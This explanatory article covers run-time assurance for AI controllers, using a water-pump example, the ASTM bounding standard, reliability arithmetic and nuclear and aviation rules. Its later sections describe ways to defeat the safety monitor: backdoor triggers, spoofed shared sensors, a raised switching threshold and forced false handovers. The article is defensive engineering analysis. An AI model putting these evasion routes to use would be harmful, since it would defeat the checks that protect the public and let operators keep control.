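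Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Ashmore (2014) partly disagrees in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The table is consistent with both views, since a fleet can demonstrate SIL 1 in two weeks but no realistic test can demonstrate the failure rates needed to protect airline passengers.

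### A simple controller behind a complex one

In run-time assurance, a complex controller, such as an AI, runs a process freely while a simple monitor watches. If the process is about to leave its safe range, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have already verified, so they don't have to verify the AI to the same standard.

The best-known version of run-time assurance is Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. Its safe controller doesn't have to be as good as its complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design, because the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety.

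Hobbs and colleagues describe how such a system saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times for the student to recover. At the third shout, the system automatically rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex controller in this case was a person, but the design worked the same way because the monitor needed only the aircraft's path, not the reason for it.

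### The switching rule on a pump

Suppose the utility lets an AI set the speed of a pump to save electricity. The pressure in the pipe must stay below 10 bar, or the pipe may burst. It must also stay above 2 bar, or dirty water may seep in through leaks. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

A monitor that waited until the pressure reached 10 bar would act too late. Engineers therefore work backwards from the limit:

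- The pump can raise the pressure by at most 0.5 bar per second, and the monitor may need 2 seconds to notice and switch. That adds up to 1 bar.
- The safe controller needs 3 seconds to stop the rise. If the rise slows steadily, that adds another 0.75 bar.
- The sensor may read 0.25 bar too low.

switching pressure = 10 − 1 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 8 bar

If the sensor reads 8 bar or more, the safe controller runs the pump; otherwise the AI does. In the worst case the pressure peaks at exactly 10 bar, so cautious engineers would switch a little earlier. They would calculate a lower switching point, perhaps 3 bar, in the same way.

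Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that are within the limits and states that are safe. When the pressure is at 9.5 bar and rising at full speed, the pipe is still within its limit. But the pressure would reach 10.25 bar even with an instant switch, so failure is already inevitable. Their own example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't stop in time.

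The safe controller can't simply stop the pump, because the pressure might then fall below 2 bar. It has to steer the pressure back to a middle value, such as 5 bar, and engineers have to verify the controller against both limits.

They also have to decide when the AI should regain control of the pump. If the AI took over again at 7.9 bar, it might immediately push the pressure back up, and the two controllers would alternate every few seconds and wear out the pump. The monitor could instead wait until the pressure had stayed below 7 bar for ten minutes, or until an operator had found the cause.

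A fixed switching point is easy to verify, but it stops the AI from using the range between 8 and 10 bar. A monitor that predicted the pressure a few seconds ahead could let the AI raise the pressure above 8 bar when it was rising slowly, but the prediction needs an accurate model of the pump and pipes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model is invalid if the real system behaves very differently.

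### The aircraft standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for this design. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones but says it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. It divides the trusted part into four components: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions, which are the safe controllers. The untrusted part can be an AI, off-the-shelf software or, in one of the standard's examples, a human pilot.

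In the standard's terms, the pump's 8-bar switching point is a "trigger threshold" and its 10-bar limit is a "predefined bound". The range between them is the recovery region. The safe controller may bring the pressure back down, after which the AI can resume, or hold it in that region indefinitely. Both outcomes are acceptable. If the pressure passes 10 bar, the run-time assurance has failed, even if the pipe survives.

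ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies:

coverage = situations the monitor can detect ∩ situations a recovery function can handle

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. For example, if someone slams a valve shut, a pressure wave can travel through the pipe in a fraction of a second. The monitor might detect the wave, but the safe controller couldn't slow the pump in time, so this situation is outside the coverage. The utility would also need a mechanical relief valve.

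False alarms receive a lot of attention because people switch off protection that annoys them. The developers of the F-16 system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers asked pilots to dive towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to, then used the results to set the system to act only about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

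### How the monitor changes the arithmetic

With run-time assurance, a dangerous failure requires two things to go wrong. The AI has to give a dangerous command, and the protection has to fail when the pump needs it:

dangerous failures per hour = dangerous commands per hour × chance that the protection fails

To reach the SIL 3 limit of one failure in 10 million hours, the utility could show that the AI gives a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours and that the protection fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The first takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, which is 3.4 years for one pump or 30 hours for 1,000 pumps. By the same rule of three, the second takes 3,000 successful tests, or about two days on a test rig that runs one test a minute. Each result has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

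This takes far less work than 30 million hours without a failure, but the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. They would be related if, for example, a faulty sensor misled both the AI and the monitor.

The monitor must also be trustworthy, a problem that Hobbs and colleagues sum up as "who checks the checker?" Supporters of Simplex answer that the switching logic should be simple enough to check completely, if possible with a mathematical proof. For the pump, a machine-checked proof could establish that the software always switches at 8 bar, but not that 8 bar is the right threshold, because that depends on how fast the real pump can raise the pressure.

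### What an attacker changes

All these calculations treat failures as accidents. If an unusual combination of sensor readings makes the AI behave dangerously, and occurs by chance once in 100 million hours, a test of 30 million hours has a 74% chance of missing it. But an attacker who found the combination could produce it at any time. An attacker who planted a backdoor would also have chosen a trigger that tests were unlikely to include.

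An attacker can weaken run-time assurance in the same way. The AI's good record no longer counts, because the attacker can make it give dangerous commands as often as they like. If it gave one every minute, protection that failed once in 1,000 uses would fail after about 17 hours on average. The utility can prevent this by not returning control to the AI after the first handover until an operator has investigated. The attacker then gets only one attempt, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

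Each model update also resets the count of failure-free hours to zero, because the new version may behave differently. If a supplier updates its model every three months, 1,000 pumps can collect only about 2.2 million hours on each version, which is enough to demonstrate SIL 1 but not SIL 2. To demonstrate SIL 3 before the next update, the supplier would need about 13,700 pumps.

Run-time assurance makes updates much easier. ASTM designed the 2021 version of its standard so that developers could upgrade the complex part after certification with few changes to the approval. The evidence about the monitor and the safe controller is still valid, and 1,000 pumps could collect the AI's 30,000 clean hours in 30 hours. But the weather might be fine that whole time, so the utility should also test each version with data from storms and other rare conditions. An update to the monitor would need a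 new set of 3,000 tests.

Pumps that run the same model also share its flaws. At the SIL 3 limit, 1,000 pumps would have one dangerous accident about every 14 months, and neighbouring utilities could help with the repairs. But an attacker who knew of a common flaw could trigger it in all 1,000 pumps on the same night. About one pipe would burst if the monitors worked independently, but every pipe might burst if the attacker could disable all the monitors through the same flaw.

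Buying the AI and the monitor from different suppliers reduces this risk, but nobody can calculate by how much. Butler and Finelli found that engineers can't assume that separately written programs fail independently. Different programmers may misunderstand the same requirement or use the same faulty component.

### The argument for autonomy, premise by premise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case for letting the AI run the pump without approval needs five premises.

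Even the AI's worst command must not be able to take the pressure outside the limits. The evidence for this would be the coverage analysis, the proof of the switching rule and the 3,000 tests. The tests would have to include a worn pump, a slow valve and a sensor at the edge of its accuracy, because the margins depend on all three.

The utility must detect tampering in time, which it can express as an inequality:

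time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

Signed files and attestation can help, but a staged and timed attack is again the best evidence. With chlorine, operators may have enough time to respond. If treated water spends six hours in a tank before it reaches customers, and operators test it by hand every hour and can shut off the supply within another hour, they have about four hours to spare. The pump's pressure could pass the limit within seconds, long before anyone noticed an altered model, so the monitor and the safe controller have to work even if an attacker controls the AI completely.

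Any harm the monitor doesn't prevent must be reversible. The utility would list every command the AI may give and the worst result of each. An inefficient pump speed wastes electricity until someone corrects it, which is acceptable. A burst main may flood homes, so the monitor has to prevent it. A person should still have to approve any command that could cause permanent harm that no monitor could stop.

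ASTM requires each recovery function, or fallback, to be available when the monitor selects it. This rules out a safe controller that would fail along with the AI because they share a power supply or network. If the final fallback is a person, evidence that they can take over has to come from unannounced drills, including some at night. Judging by the SANS survey on manual operation, few plants could provide that evidence today.

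Finally, someone must be accountable. EASA suggests that regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation. The utility would need a named manager with the power to switch the AI off, a contract setting out the supplier's duties, and logs showing which controller gave each command. These measures don't directly make a failure less likely, but they give the manager a reason and the authority to stop the AI after a near miss.

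All five premises have to be true, so a strong test record can't make up for an untested fallback. If the utility were 95% sure of each premise, and the doubts were unrelated, it could be only 77% sure of all five.

### Whether a person makes the system safer

Many regulators want a person to approve important actions. The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants, for instance, advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. One good reason is that people can notice things no sensor was designed to detect, such as an odd smell or a contractor digging near a pipe. They can also refuse an instruction that is technically permitted but obviously wrong. Compulsory approval also makes it clear who made the decision.

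Engineers who study automation reply that people are often poor at this job. EASA notes that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Suppose an operator reviews 50 recommendations a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The operator would see a dangerous one about every 200 days, after approving thousands of good ones, and by then would probably no longer be checking each one carefully.

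People can also be too slow. In the F-16, the instructor saw the danger and called out in time, but the only person who could act was unconscious. An operator with eight seconds to stop a pressure rise would have to notice it, understand it and find the right control.

Supporters of run-time assurance take a third position, accepting autonomy only within limits that engineers have verified. This suits the pump better than human approval does, because the danger develops quickly and is easy to measure. It suits chlorine dosing less well, because the safe dose changes with the weather. A delay of a few minutes does almost no harm there, so the operator has time to consider each approval properly.

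### What nuclear and aviation rules require

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued Part 53, a licensing rule for new reactors that it described as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades (NRC, 2026). The rule creates a category of plant called a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", which must meet its safety criteria without counting on human action to limit an accident (eCFR, *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*).

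Plants in this category can use "generally licensed" reactor operators, according to the NRC's *Part 53*. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* supports the change, arguing that operator requirements designed for large plants can make smaller or more autonomous reactors much more expensive.

Part 53 sensibly eases the requirements for operators only after the owner shows that safety doesn't depend on an operator's actions. The rule doesn't explicitly allow an AI to run a reactor, and a design could meet the criterion through physics alone, for example with coolant that keeps circulating when the pumps stop. A utility could apply the same test to its pump by asking whether the pipe would survive if neither the AI nor the operator did anything right.

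European aviation has moved more slowly towards full autonomy. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover assistance to people (Level 1) and teamwork between people and AI (Level 2). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

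In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper on Level 3, exploring operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The agency took comments until August. It describes the paper as exploratory, so the paper is a step towards future rules and doesn't permit anyone to fly without human oversight.

EASA's principle of proportionality is useful well beyond aviation. A tool may need no approval of its own if something else fully and independently verifies its output, but a tool that people rely on without such a check needs evidence in proportion to the risk. Run-time assurance uses the same reasoning, but the check happens while the system is running.

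### Where the design fails

Run-time assurance needs a safe range that engineers can write down. Pressure has one, but many tasks that companies want to give AI agents don't. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) considers agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate checks each change before it takes effect, but the assurance is only probabilistic because the danger is a mistake in meaning rather than a number outside its limits. The utility would have the same problem with an agent that rewrote its maintenance schedule, because no gauge shows when a schedule has become unsafe.

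Sometimes the monitor can't measure the danger without using AI itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes a drone system that turns a neural network's output about the ground into symbols, then uses them to reason about safety before it lands. The reasoning may be easy to check, but it still depends on the network correctly identifying what is below. If the network mistakes a pond for a car park, the system will approve an unsafe landing even if its reasoning is correct.

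A series of commands can also be harmful even if each one is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing safety filters mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still finish its journey with the resources it has left. The pump's AI could likewise keep the pressure between 3 and 8 bar all day but still empty the reservoir by evening. The utility would need a second monitor to compare the water left with the demand expected before the reservoir refills.

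The most serious weakness under attack is a sensor shared by the AI and the monitor. If an intruder makes the pressure sensor read 5 bar while the real pressure climbs to 10, both will be wrong and the safe controller will never take over. ASTM's input manager is supposed to catch bad data by checking that readings are within range and consistent with one another. It would flag a pressure of 500 bar, or a pump that sped up without any effect on the pressure. But a careful attacker would also falsify the pump's reported speed so that the readings matched. Like the chlorine dosing system, the monitor therefore needs a separate sensor that the attacker can't reach. The relief valve protects even better against this attack because the water pressure opens it directly, without any software.

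An intruder could also attack the monitor itself, for instance by changing the switching point from 8 bar to 80. The utility can reduce this risk by storing the switching point in hardware that staff can change only on site. An attacker might also trigger false handovers repeatedly until frustrated operators switched the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues list a larger attack surface among the drawbacks of run-time assurance, along with more components that can break and more evidence needed for certification.

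The design also needs a safe state to return to. A car can usually stop, and a pump can settle at 5 bar. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its safe controller may have to keep it circling until someone finds a way to land. If every available action is dangerous, a monitor cannot keep the system safe.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller could meet the requirements. That advice counts against using the AI on this pump, because the safe controller can already hold the pressure at 5 bar. The AI would add only electricity savings, which would have to pay for the monitor, the extra sensor, the tests and the drills.
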